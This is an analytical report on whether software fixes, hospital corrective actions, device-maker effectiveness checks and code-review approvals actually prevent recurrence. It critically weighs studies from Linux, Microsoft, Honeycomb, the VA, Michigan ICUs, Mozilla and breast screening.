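Researchers know more about faulty fixes for individual bugs than about failed action items, because public software projects keep detailed histories. The classic study, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which are hard to reproduce in a test because they depend on the timing of simultaneous operations.

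Yin and colleagues also found that the people who wrote and reviewed the incorrect fixes usually knew too little about the code. For example, developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. This doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the errors, since such developers might also have written 27% of the correct fixes.

These systems are old, and tools and testing have changed greatly since, so the figures are more useful as a warning that faulty fixes can be common than as an estimate of how common they are in a modern web service. Dang and colleagues' recurrence rate of about 6% is newer, but it leaves out repairs that never worked.

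Another approach is to count reopened bugs, which developers closed and later had to open again. *Developer Prioritization in Bug Repositories* (2017) reports that 246 of 1,530 bugs (16%) had been reopened in a data set from Eclipse, a programming tool. The data set is a small selection from about 300,000 reports, so 16% may not be the rate for Eclipse as a whole.

Reopened bugs are easy to count, but the count is only loosely related to how many fixes failed. *Anvaya* (2015), a study of how bug reports move through a tracking system, found that developers also reopened bugs they had earlier declined to fix or had wrongly marked as duplicates, and these reopenings didn't involve a failed fix. The count can also miss failed fixes, because a user who encounters an old bug again may file a new report. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), a catalogue of good practice, includes the aim that closed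 bugs should stay closed, but it lists the process for achieving this as "Unknown".

A fix can also remove one fault and create another. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) looked for this among regressions, which are bugs that break something that used to work. They traced 1,579 regressions to the changes that had caused or fixed them. Of the 1,542 changes that fixed a regression, 60 (about 4%) had also introduced another. This is much lower than Yin and colleagues' figure, partly because it leaves out fixes that only partly repaired the original bug and fixes whose side effects nobody traced.

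In one chain of bugs, Linux crashed when it tried to use nonexistent entries in a table of graphics memory. Developers fixed this by limiting access to the valid range, but the new code got the size of the table wrong on an older Intel chipset. The fix for that caused a third bug. The last repair came 290 days after the first report, and a lead developer complained about "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

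If an assessor counted only returns of the original crash, the first fix would have a perfect record. A broader assessment would also count the bugs it caused against the decision to approve it, if a review could have caught them. The follow-up window also matters, because in 68 of the 100 chains that Xiao and colleagues found, the bugs appeared in more than one major version of Linux. Checking only the version that contained the fix would have missed many of them.

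### Repeat incidents at cloud companies

Whole incidents are harder to match than bugs, because each can involve many systems and teams. The largest study, Microsoft's *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), used records of about 100,000 incidents in more than 1,000 services. Its main aim was to have a language model suggest causes for new incidents by showing it similar old ones. To see how often a useful precedent existed, the researchers scored the similarity between new incidents and their closest matches in the archive, with higher scores meaning more similar. The best match scored above 0.8 for 18.8% of incidents and below 0.2 for 10.7%.

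The 18.8% is not a rate of failed fixes. The search for matches relied on incident titles and summaries, and two outages with similar descriptions can have different causes. Zhang and colleagues also give two reasons why faults with the same cause return. Some faults, such as broken hardware, are unavoidable. If an engineer replaces a failed disk and another disk fails next month, that doesn't show the replacement was a bad fix. Other faults return because it can take weeks or months to release a fix or to get customers to install it.

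*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of one Microsoft email service, reports a very different figure. Experienced engineers sorted a year's 653 incidents into categories by cause. Of these, 163 (25%) belonged to a new category, and the other 75% had a precedent. The studies used different rules for matching incidents, as well as covering different services. A category such as "full disk" will include many more incidents than a rule that requires nearly identical descriptions.

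In the email service, 93.8% of recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days. One type, in which a network problem cut off the authentication service, occurred 22 times in a week. If permanent fixes often take weeks or months, many of these repeats probably happened before there was a fix to test. Some may have been a single continuing problem that set off repeated alerts. Chen, Xie and colleagues list unresolved causes, weaknesses in the wider system and unreliable outside services as explanations for repeats, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

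A team may also have decided to accept the failure. Reed observed an organisation where teams could choose not to make a repair if they thought a series of short outages would cost less than the work, so a repeat outage there might be what the team expected.

To use repeat incidents as a measure of whether fixes hold, a company would therefore need to record whether it had deployed a fix before the repeat, and whether that fix was meant to prevent the failure or only to limit it. Neither Microsoft study reports this.

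### Does any incident really repeat?

Fred Hebert, an engineer at the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, rejects the idea of repeat incidents. He bases his argument in Honeycomb's *There Are No Repeat Incidents* (2023) on two outages that looked almost the same.

Honeycomb's programs fetched passwords and other secrets from an Amazon service when they started. In December 2021, that service began to fail intermittently. Programs already running carried on, but others couldn't start. Honeycomb's engineers stopped all deployments so that nothing would restart, and moved data by hand to keep disks from filling. Eventually they extracted the secrets and pasted them into configuration files. In their reviews, they decided that the problem was too rare and awkward to justify preventive work, especially as they were moving to a new platform where it would look different. Instead, they studied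 how they had responded.

In September 2022, the Amazon service failed again. This time, Honeycomb was in the middle of a deployment, so most of its query engine was down before anyone could act. But the engineers immediately recognised the error messages, retrieved the commands they had used in 2021, made a plan and divided up the work. They avoided damage that had previously taken more than a day to clean up. They also had enough attention left to make a lasting improvement by setting up copies of the secrets and writing code that let Honeycomb use them from another Amazon region. Its programs could then start even if the local service failed.

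Hebert concludes that people gain experience from an incident, and that this changes how a similar one unfolds. He is right that a simple count of recurrences would miss something important here, because the response was far better when the failure returned.

However, experience doesn't always have this effect. Saha and Hoi (2022), in *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps*, analysed about 2,000 incident investigations at Salesforce, a business software company. They measured how closely an incident repeated an earlier one by how many words the two shared in their descriptions of symptom, cause and resolution. Repeated incidents took about as long to resolve as new ones. Word overlap is a crude test, but the result suggests that experience alone doesn't greatly improve the response. Saha and Hoi blame the lack of a good way to reuse past investigations.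 Honeycomb had one, since its engineers could search a tagged record of what they had done nine months earlier.

The more basic problem is that Hebert's argument works only if failures must be identical to count as the same. No two heart attacks are identical either, but doctors can still count them. "Honeycomb's programs cannot start because the secrets service is unavailable" is a reasonable class of failure, and it happened twice. It is also something Honeycomb could control, unlike the Amazon outage itself. Lunney and colleagues make much the same observation as Hebert, quoting a colleague who said that incidents rarely repeat but sometimes "rhyme". They advise reviewing similar incidents together so that one fix can address several risks.

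Counting the class also lets us judge a decision at Honeycomb. The engineers hadn't made a fix before the second outage, but they had decided to keep running with the weakness in place, which is a kind of approval. The second outage showed that this decision did not hold. Hebert himself says that the eventual solution feels "downright obvious", and thinks the team missed it at first because the emergency had used up so much of their energy. So the decision may have been understandable, but it still didn't hold, and praise for the improved response could easily hide that.

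An assessor can keep both facts by recording whether a class of failure returned and, if it did, how much harm it caused and how long recovery took. The assessor would record Honeycomb's case as a recurrence with a better recovery and Google's server outage as a recurrence with much less damage. They would also count the change Honeycomb made after the second outage as a fix, though only another failure of the Amazon service would properly test it.

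### What the industry's delivery measures leave out

Many software teams already collect figures that sound close to durability. The best known come from DORA, a research programme at Google that studies how well organisations deliver software. Two of its measures, deployment frequency and the lead time for changes, concern speed. The other three concern what goes wrong:

- **Change failure rate** is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent repair.
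- **Rework rate** is the share of deployments that were unplanned and that the team made because of an incident in production.
- **Time to restore** is how long recovery takes. DORA now limits it to recovery from failed deployments.

The change failure rate comes closest to measuring durability. It resembles an escaped-failure rate with a very short follow-up window, though it also includes failures that no review could have caught. The short window is a serious limitation because Microsoft's July update, for example, would have counted as a success.

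The rework rate measures how much of a team's work goes into unplanned repairs, but not whether those repairs lasted. Time to restore measures how quickly a team mitigates a failure, which tells us almost nothing about whether the fix will last. A team can become very quick at recovering from a failure because the same failure happens every week.

Suppose two teams each make 100 deployments in a quarter. Each has five failed deployments, makes five unplanned repairs and typically recovers in 20 minutes. The first team has five unrelated faults and fixes each one once. The second has the same double-charging fault five times and declares it fixed each time. The failure, repair and recovery figures are the same for both teams, so they don't show that the second team's first four fixes failed.

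This gap existed in practice at Reed's organisation. He chose it because it counted as high-performing under the guidelines in DORA's State of DevOps reports, yet its teams could knowingly let small outages return. That may have been a good use of their time. But anyone who wanted to know whether the organisation's fixes held would also have needed a link from each new incident to any earlier fix that was supposed to prevent it. Such links take little effort to record.

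## Do corrective actions hold in hospitals and regulated industry?

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, has required them since 1997 to investigate their most serious failures, and most states require this too. An investigation is supposed to produce corrective actions, which are fixes as defined earlier. The overseers are the managers and senior clinicians who order or accept these actions.

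### How hospitals choose a fix

The usual method is root cause analysis. A team reads the records, interviews the people involved, works out what contributed to the failure and proposes changes to stop it from happening again. At one 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State, the team typically had six to eight members, including a quality officer and senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved. They met once or twice, finished within 30 to 60 days, and sent their report to two hospital committees and the state.

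Researchers who study these investigations often rank proposed fixes with a hierarchy from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. Hospitals themselves may not use such hierarchies widely. The ranking depends mainly on how much a fix relies on people remembering to do the right thing. Training, warnings and double checks are weak. Checklists, software improvements and extra staff are medium, because they change the system but still need people to cooperate. Strong fixes change the equipment, the building or the process so that the error becomes difficult or impossible. At the online shop, a weak response to the double charges would be to remind developers about repeat payments. A medium response would be to add the problem to the review checklist, and a strong one would be to make the payment system refuse a second charge for the same order.

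This ranking has a sensible argument behind it. Many errors are slips by experienced people who know the correct procedure and carry it out without much conscious thought. More training adds little to what they know. A reminder might help for a while, but attention drifts and new staff arrive who never heard it.

By this standard, hospitals rarely choose strong fixes. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies covering 2,818 investigations at 171 hospitals. Training made up 27% of the 4,579 recommendations extracted, and another 14% were too vague to classify. One of the 11 studies, *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020), covered two years of serious incidents at all of Hong Kong's public hospitals. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) sampled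 300 investigations of the most harmful incidents in three Australian states. *From safety science to operational reality* (Peerally, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) examined recommendations by England's national patient safety investigators.

| Study | What the researchers classified | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lea and colleagues | 3,262 recommendations that fitted the hierarchy | 7% | 28% | 65% |
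| Kwok and colleagues | 760 recommendations | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 classifications of 1,006 recommendations | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Peerally and colleagues | 39 recommendations | 0% | 8% | 92% |

The share of strong fixes is low everywhere, but the split between medium and weak fixes is less informative. Lea and colleagues used a version of the hierarchy in which writing a new policy is weak and improving an existing one is medium, although both depend on staff reading and following the policy. Reviewing or improving existing policies was the most common type of recommendation in Australia, and counting it as weak would raise the weak share there from 43% to 62%.

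Counting recommendations can also make investigations look worse than they are, since one strong fix may be enough. In the Australian sample, 20% of investigations proposed at least one strong fix.

One reason for the weak fixes is that investigators tend to find fault with people, and the obvious remedy when a nurse forgets a step is to remind the nurse. Almost half of the contributing factors that Bowditch and colleagues classified concerned staff or patients, and 32 of the 300 investigations identified nothing else. In Hong Kong, 30% of root causes were failures to follow a policy. Kwok and colleagues noticed that many reports recorded a violation when a member of staff had only forgotten a step.

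Bowditch and colleagues recommend independent, professional investigators, and cite England's national body as an example. But independence doesn't seem to be enough, as 36 of the 39 English recommendations were weak. Investigators told Peerally and colleagues that they had softened some recommendations because the recipient organisations called them unachievable. These organisations also complained that the recommendations came without a business case, and one interviewee said that some "ended up in the bin". However, policy is a natural tool for a national body, and hospitals could in principle turn a national policy into stronger local changes.

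### Do weak fixes fail more often?

The New York hospital seems at first to show that they do. Between 2001 and 2008 it carried out 302 root cause analyses. The most common solutions were training (20%), changes of process (19.6%) and reinforcing existing policies (15.2%). After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, for example, the investigators decided that the counting policy was effective as written, attributed the event to human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. Surgical teams went on leaving objects inside patients, and medication errors and operations on the wrong part of the body also kept returning. The researchers who reviewed these records suggested that the type and quality of the solutions were to blame. (They give the number of solutions as both 731 and 499. The lower figure fits their average of 4.7 per analysis.)

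The records are weak evidence for this conclusion. Only 106 of the 302 analyses proposed any solution. In the other 196, the team decided that care had met the required standard and that no action was needed. So a type of event that recurred after an analysis had not necessarily recurred after a fix. The researchers also counted the solutions teams proposed without establishing whether the hospital carried them out. They did not compare recurrence after weak fixes with recurrence after strong ones, which is the comparison needed to test the hierarchy.

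Treating any return of a broad type of event as a failure can also lead an assessor to reject a fix that worked. Suppose a hospital leaves an object inside four patients a year, and a good fix halves the rate. If the events are independent, there is still an 86% chance of at least one in the following year. The assessor would have to compare rates to see the improvement.

The rate of reported surgical adverse events did fall at the VA's hospitals, which also use root cause analysis. *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room* (Neily, Soncrant and colleagues, 2018) found a drop from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000 procedures between 2000 and 2017. Some of the decline could reflect less reporting, and we can't tell from it which fixes were responsible. Still, it shows that a type of event can keep returning while becoming much rarer.

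Eight of the 11 studies in Lea and colleagues' review said that recommendations should prevent recurrence, but none reported comprehensive data on whether they did. Only the study of the New York hospital reported that similar incidents had returned. In another study, managers rated the effects of 277 completed actions. They judged that 84% had made things better or much better and that none had made things worse. The managers were assessing changes at their own hospitals, so their ratings are poor evidence that the fixes held.

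Lea and colleagues also note that such hierarchies came largely from outside health care, and that their use within it rests on "minimal empirical evidence". The idea that stronger actions better prevent recurrence is therefore mostly an assumption, though a reasonable one. In Donabedian's terms, an assessor who marks down a manager for ordering more training is judging process, because nobody has yet checked the outcome.

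Some indirect evidence supports the two ends of the hierarchy. For training, *Long-term outcomes of a paediatric quality improvement project in Central Asia* (Jullien, Abdulkhafizovich and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 37 studies from low- and middle-income countries. The effects of training alone tended to decline over time. The effects of training combined with group problem-solving among staff persisted, and those of group problem-solving alone grew. But these studies measured whether health workers followed good practice, not whether a particular failure returned, and the median follow-up was only six months.

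The best evidence for physical redesign comes from the VA's psychiatric wards. Staff used a checklist to find hazards that patients could use to harm or kill themselves, such as certain bed and wall fixtures or breakable glass, so that hospitals could remove them. *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (2016) used root cause analysis reports from all VA hospitals to count suicides on these wards from 2000 to 2015. Before the checklist, there were 4.2 suicides per 100,000 admissions. The rate later fell to 0.74, according to SPRC's *Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, a summary from a US suicide prevention centre, and only one suicide occurred on the wards between 2011 and 2015. VA Research Currents, the department's research magazine, credits the "hardwiring of changes into the architecture" of the wards.

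This fits the idea that strong fixes last, because a removed hazard stays removed when staff leave or lose interest. But the study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, with no outside comparison group, so other improvements in psychiatric care could have contributed. The events were also rare, which makes the exact rates uncertain. And the result concerns one kind of harm with an unusually clear physical cause, so redesign may not work as well against, say, a missed diagnosis.

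### Improvements that researchers followed up

If weak and medium fixes usually failed, improvements that rely on staff behaviour should fade after the project that introduced them ends. Several projects have long enough follow-up to test this.

One project aimed to prevent cardiac arrests among children in heart intensive care units in the United States. Staff identified the patients at highest risk and used five simple measures, including short team meetings twice a day, to help them notice and discuss signs of decline. These measures did not make mistakes impossible, but during the 18-month project, the risk-adjusted rate of cardiac arrest at 15 hospitals fell by 30% from its earlier level.

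*Sustained Performance of Cardiac Arrest Prevention in Pediatric Cardiac Intensive Care Units* (Mueller, Bailly and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the improvement lasted at 17 participating hospitals. It compares 13,082 admissions during the project with 16,284 in a two-year period that began in March 2020. The cardiac arrest rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was 2.8% in both periods. The odds ratio for an arrest between the two periods was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.19), so a modest rise or fall remains possible.

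Results varied widely around this average. At five of the 17 hospitals, the rate rose by at least one percentage point, including one where it rose from 2.1% to 5.2%. Mueller and colleagues surveyed the doctors and nurses who had led the project at each hospital, and scored each hospital from 0 to 20 on how fully it had built the project into its routines and kept it going.

| Hospitals | Rate during project | Rate in follow-up | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
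|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with scores above the median | 3.2% | 2.4% | 0.74 (0.60 to 0.91) |
| 9 with scores at or below the median | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.42 (1.16 to 1.75) |

The estimated odds of an arrest fell at all eight hospitals with high scores and at only one of the other nine. This suggests that hospitals had to keep working to sustain the improvement. None of the five hospitals where the odds rose most said they had kept up their efforts, compared with eight of the other 12. None of the five taught the project's methods to new staff during induction, compared with seven of the other 12.

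However, all five had kept reviewing their cardiac arrests. Almost every hospital did this, so the reviews can't explain why some did better than others. An assessor who checked only whether a hospital still investigated its failures would have found nothing wrong at these five.

The role of engagement is uncertain for several reasons. Mueller and colleagues sent out the survey after the follow-up period had ended, when respondents may have known how their hospital had done. The engagement score also combines work done during the project with work done later. The less engaged hospitals had the lower rate during the project but the higher rate afterward, so part of the change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study also did not compare these hospitals with any outside the project.

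A longer record comes from Michigan, where intensive care units worked together to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins. Across 121 units in 73 hospitals, the average rate fell from 2.5 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use in 2004 to 0.76 in 2013, a drop of about 70%. The improvement lasted nearly ten years, but the units kept working to maintain it throughout that time by teaching the methods to new staff, collecting infection data every month and reporting the results to hospital leaders.

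It is hard to know how much of the fall to credit to the project. The ten-year analysis and an earlier follow-up, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010), both used a cohort design, which shows how the participating units changed but not what would have happened to them without the project. Infections were also falling elsewhere. *Preventing bloodstream infections* (2011) reports that the number of patients in US intensive care units with a central-line infection fell by 63% between 2001 and 2009. This figure is hard to compare with the Michigan results because it covers different years and uses a different measure. The Michigan programme had also spread to 45 states, so subtracting the national trend could remove some of the programme's own effect.

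*Impact of intensified prevention measures on rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection* tracked central-line infections and other bloodstream infections that patients acquired in the same intensive care units during a national programme in Israel. If central-line infections fell because of measures aimed at them, other infections should have fallen less. The yearly counts give the following rates.

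| Year | Central-line infections per 1,000 line-days | Other bloodstream infections per 1,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 2014 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 2019 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

From 2012 to 2014, central-line infections halved while the others rose slightly. The programme could explain this difference, but so could a change in how hospitals classified some infections. From 2014 to 2019, both rates fell by a little under half. The first gain therefore held, but the later one may be due more to general improvements in care than to anything specific to central lines.

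The longest gap between a project's end and its follow-up was in Central Asia. From 2012 to 2014, the World Health Organization tried to improve children's hospital care in Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan through training, supervision visits, and supplies of medicines and equipment. Jullien and colleagues later reviewed 2,095 medical records from 2012, 2015 and 2021 of young children with respiratory infections or diarrhoea. An independent team collected the data, whereas the people running the project had helped to assess it when it ended.

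A study in Kyrgyzstan compared five hospitals from the project with five others. The share of unnecessary admissions at the project hospitals fell from 43.7% in 2012 to 21.6% in 2015, and was 24.1% in 2021. The comparison hospitals also improved at first, but by less, and later lost some of the gains. This is fairly good evidence that the project had a lasting effect, though each group had only five hospitals.

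The same project achieved less in Tajikistan. Unnecessary admissions at eight project hospitals fell from 48.8% to 44.9% and then to 41.1%. By 2021, ten hospitals outside the project were at 41.6%, so the project may have made no difference to this measure. Without earlier data for those ten hospitals, nobody can tell whether their rate had also fallen. Prescriptions of oral rehydration salts, a basic treatment for diarrhoea, rose and then fell back. Jullien and colleagues contradict themselves on unnecessary antibiotics for diarrhoea, saying in one place that their use returned to the original level and in another that it stayed well below it.

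The same fix can hold in one place and fail in another because of differences in supply. Doctors in Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan were trained to prescribe zinc, which children with diarrhoea should also receive. Such training is a weak fix by the VA's ranking, but in Tajikistan, where hospitals had a free and uninterrupted supply of zinc, the share of these children who were prescribed it rose from 52% to 84%. In Kyrgyzstan, most hospitals and pharmacies didn't stock it, and doctors hardly ever prescribed it.

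In these follow-ups, some fixes that relied on people lasted for years, at least where staff kept measuring the results and teaching newcomers. The hierarchy is therefore more plausibly read as a ranking of how much upkeep fixes need than as a prediction that the weaker ones will fade. If so, a manager who orders training and arranges for someone to repeat it and watch the results has made a better decision than one who orders the same training once, although the hierarchy would rank both the same.

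### Effectiveness checks in regulated industry

Medical device makers have to check whether their fixes worked. In the United States, the rules changed on 2 February 2026, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) took effect. It incorporates ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for how device makers manage quality.

When a product or process fails to meet a requirement, the standard's clause on corrective action requires the manufacturer to find the cause, decide how to stop the problem from recurring, and do it. The manufacturer must then verify that the change hasn't made the device less safe or broken another rule, and review whether the action was effective. The previous US regulation similarly required manufacturers to verify or validate that a corrective action worked and did not harm the finished device. JD Supra's legal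 commentary *Harmony and Me* describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar overall.

These rules would appeal to anyone who wants to measure durability because they separate carrying out a fix from showing that it worked, which many of the software teams and hospitals described so far did not do. Companies commonly require the effectiveness check before closing the record, so a closed action should mean that the fix was checked as well as completed.

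But the standard leaves the manufacturer to decide how long to wait before the check, what counts as the same problem, and how many recurrences would show that the action had failed. A company could check a new assembly procedure after 30 days by confirming that every worker had completed the training. To measure whether the fix held, though, it would need to look at later results, such as the number of defects in the next 10,000 devices.

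Inspectors can challenge a poor effectiveness check, and their methods have changed. FDA's FAQ *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) explains that the agency stopped using its old inspection technique when the new rule took effect and moved to a new inspection programme. It is too early to know whether this will improve the checks.

Evidence on how well closed corrective actions hold is scarce. One useful case comes from a related field, medical laboratories. In *The ‘Double Helix’ model of quality monitoring*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the laboratory of a large women's and children's hospital in Chengdu, China. Between 2021 and 2024, the laboratory's own assessors recorded 35 failures to meet ISO 15189, the quality standard for medical laboratories, and outside assessors recorded 67. Yang and colleagues counted a new finding as a recurrence if it concerned the same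 specific clause as an earlier one that the laboratory had fully corrected and formally closed.

By this rule, four of 28 earlier findings from internal assessments recurred (14%), as did 12 of 47 from external ones (26%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The rule is also fairly broad, since two unrelated faults can break the same clause. Even so, closing a finding didn't guarantee that the problem wouldn't return.

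The recurrences were discovered after an average of 15 months for internal findings and 18 months for external ones. An effectiveness check three months after each fix would have come long before that. But the assessments were annual, so some problems may have returned much earlier without being recorded.

Yang and colleagues also calculated a yearly effectiveness rate that looks reasonable but can mislead. They divided the year's recurrences by all findings from previous years and subtracted the result from one. For external assessments, the rate rose from 83% in 2023 to 85% in 2024 even though recurrences rose from five to seven, because the total of earlier findings had grown from 29 to 47. If the laboratory had the same number of recurrences every year, the rate would keep rising as earlier findings accumulated. Tracking each year's fixes separately for the same length of time would avoid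 this.

The published effectiveness rates for different types of action can't test the VA's hierarchy, because the laboratory seems to have ordered training after every finding, which leaves no group of fixes without training for comparison. The rate for training after external assessments, 94.7%, also doesn't fit the other numbers. If all 67 findings led to training and 12 were recurrences, it should be 82%. Changes to the laboratory's software, which the hierarchy ranks above training, had a rate of 71%, based on only seven changes.

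Another problem is that the definition, read literally, counts an action as ineffective if the finding that prompted it was a recurrence. Suppose the laboratory responded to a mislabelled reagent in 2022 with training, and to another in 2023 with a software change. The second finding shows that the training didn't hold, but the formula would count the software change as ineffective, even though nobody had tested it yet. To judge both decisions, an assessor would have to link the second finding to the training, then wait to see whether there was a third after the software change.

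## Do approvals hold, and do credentials predict it?

Unlike a fix, an approval doesn't come with a particular failure to watch for, because the approved change can go wrong in many ways. A failure counts against the reviewer only once someone traces it back to that change. The most useful evidence therefore comes from fields that approve many things and keep good records of what happened later.

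### Code review under a heavier load

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was handling 3.1 times as many proposed changes as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. Human review became less frequent and less thorough, and automated review increased to make up for it.

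| Type of review | Share of changes before | Share of changes by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer went on commenting on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

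The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, although more bad changes should have got through if those reviewers had been stopping a lot of them. He and colleagues also found that in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

One explanation is that the lost review added little. Reviewers may have dropped comments about style but kept those about faults, or skipped reviewing changes that were safe anyway. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people used to catch.

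Another explanation is that the harm was real but the measures missed it. Fourteen days is short, given how long Microsoft's July bug stayed dormant. The follow-up check counted only fixes by the developer who had made the original change, and there was no data on whether the fix touched the same files. It also didn't compare closely reviewed changes with lightly reviewed ones, so it is weak evidence of what review contributes. There is some sign of harm in the study's estimates, where bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times while all changes rose 1.8 times. The extra fixes could be repairs to new mistakes, or developers could have been using AI to clear a backlog of old ones. Records from the company's bug tracker would be needed to tell which.

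These results make a large and immediate rise in bad approvals unlikely, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. The results don't rule out a smaller or slower rise, so they would be a poor reason to cut human review further.

A coarse follow-up check can overstate how many approved changes introduced a problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 changes by AI agents for 30 days after they were merged into popular open-source projects. For 22.9% of the changes, a later bug fix touched at least one of the same files, but only 4.5% had a fix that repaired something the original change had introduced. To identify these repairs, two people labelled a sample, and a language model that agreed well with human labels classified the rest.

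So about four in five of the changes the loose rule flagged were false alarms. If worse reviewing raised the true rate by a fifth, from 4.5% to 5.4%, the loose count might rise from 22.9% to 23.8%, which an assessor could easily attribute to chance. The short window is a smaller problem, at least for quick failures, since half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agents' changes with human changes in the same projects over the same months, and found that the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Studies disagree about how long agents' code survives, but counting verified fixes comes closer to measuring escaped failures because it includes only repairs. It is still weak evidence about reviewers, because many of these failures may be in changes that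 no person reviewed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study in which 61.4% of agents' changes had no recorded human review.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, records which code changes later cause a regression. Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, used these records as a proxy for review quality. Of 66,318 changes, 25.6% caused a regression. A developer can ask either a named person or a group to review a change, and any member of the group can take the review. The odds of a regression were 30% lower for group requests, after accounting for factors such as the size of the change and the team.

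Extra reviewers don't explain this, because changes averaged 1.16 completed reviews either way. People who choose a review themselves may be better suited to it than people chosen by the author. But authors decided which kind of request to make, so the changes may have differed in ways the statistical model didn't account for.

The number of comments from reviewers and other colleagues had no clear relationship with regressions. This is some evidence that the comments lost at He's company mattered little. But people tend to comment more on changes that look risky. If their comments made those changes about as safe as ordinary ones, there would be no clear relationship even though the comments had helped.

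### Do experienced reviewers let fewer bugs through?

An earlier study of Mozilla's reviewers, *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015), examined 28,127 reviews of code that entered the main repository in 2013. It traced each later bug fix to the change that had last touched the lines the fix replaced. By this method, 54% of the reviews had approved a change that led to a bug.

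This is much too high to use as an escaped-failure rate. Mozilla's tracker mixed bugs with requests for new features, and the researchers treated every entry as a bug. The last change to a line also may not be the one that broke it. But the method can be useful for comparing reviewers if its errors affect them all about equally.

Reviewers with less experience or longer queues of pending requests missed slightly more bugs. Across Mozilla, the model's coefficients imply that a reviewer with ten times as many past reviews was about three percentage points less likely to approve a faulty change, and that doubling a reviewer's queue was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in that likelihood. If busier reviewers at He's company got worse by a similar amount, counts of reversed changes would probably not have shown it.

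Other research found an effect in the same direction. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, cites an analysis of more than 100,000 reviews in open-source projects such as Apache and Linux, which found that expertise in the relevant part of the system was a good indicator of review quality. The briefing lists similar findings from Microsoft, Mozilla, OpenStack and Qt, a toolkit for building applications.

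However, a replication raised doubts about how stable such findings are. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reran an award-winning analysis of Qt by McIntosh and colleagues on the original data, then applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. They asked whether features of the reviews, such as reviewers' expertise and the length of discussion, helped explain how many defects appeared in each directory of code after release.

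The answer changed from one release to the next and depended on which of several overlapping variables the researchers kept in the model. Discussion length was among the most influential variables in Qt but made no significant difference in Chrome. When Krutauz and colleagues removed all the review measures, the model fitted the data almost as well. Past defects, the amount of code and the number of authors were generally more informative. McIntosh discussed the results with them and agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than these traditional ones.

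A further analysis suggested why review can seem to matter more than it does. Files with many past defects tended to have more changes that went through without discussion, and more defects later. Limited review could therefore be correlated with later defects because both are common in files with a history of defects.

The replication makes the small effect of experience reported by Kononenko and colleagues less convincing, because the reviewers they compared may have worked on different code. It doesn't directly contradict their finding, because they studied individual reviews rather than whole directories.

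### Breast screening

A radiologist who clears a scan as normal is also giving an approval. Cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next planned one are called interval cancers. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts these at around 30% of cancers in screened women. Some grow so fast that they weren't there at the time of the scan, and some were there but didn't show up on mammography, the X-ray method used in screening. In other cases, the radiologist missed a visible cancer, and only these are escaped failures. Someone has to look at the old scan again to identify them.

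In other respects, interval cancers are a better measure than anything in code review. A diagnosis is a clear event, and the screening schedule provides a natural follow-up window. The main danger is that a reader could avoid interval cancers by recalling every woman for further tests. English screening therefore records both how many cancers each reader finds and how often the reader recalls women. The programme often plots one against the other, according to *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019). It also learns from the further tests which recalls were unnecessary, whereas the online shop rarely learns whether its engineer rejected a change unnecessarily.

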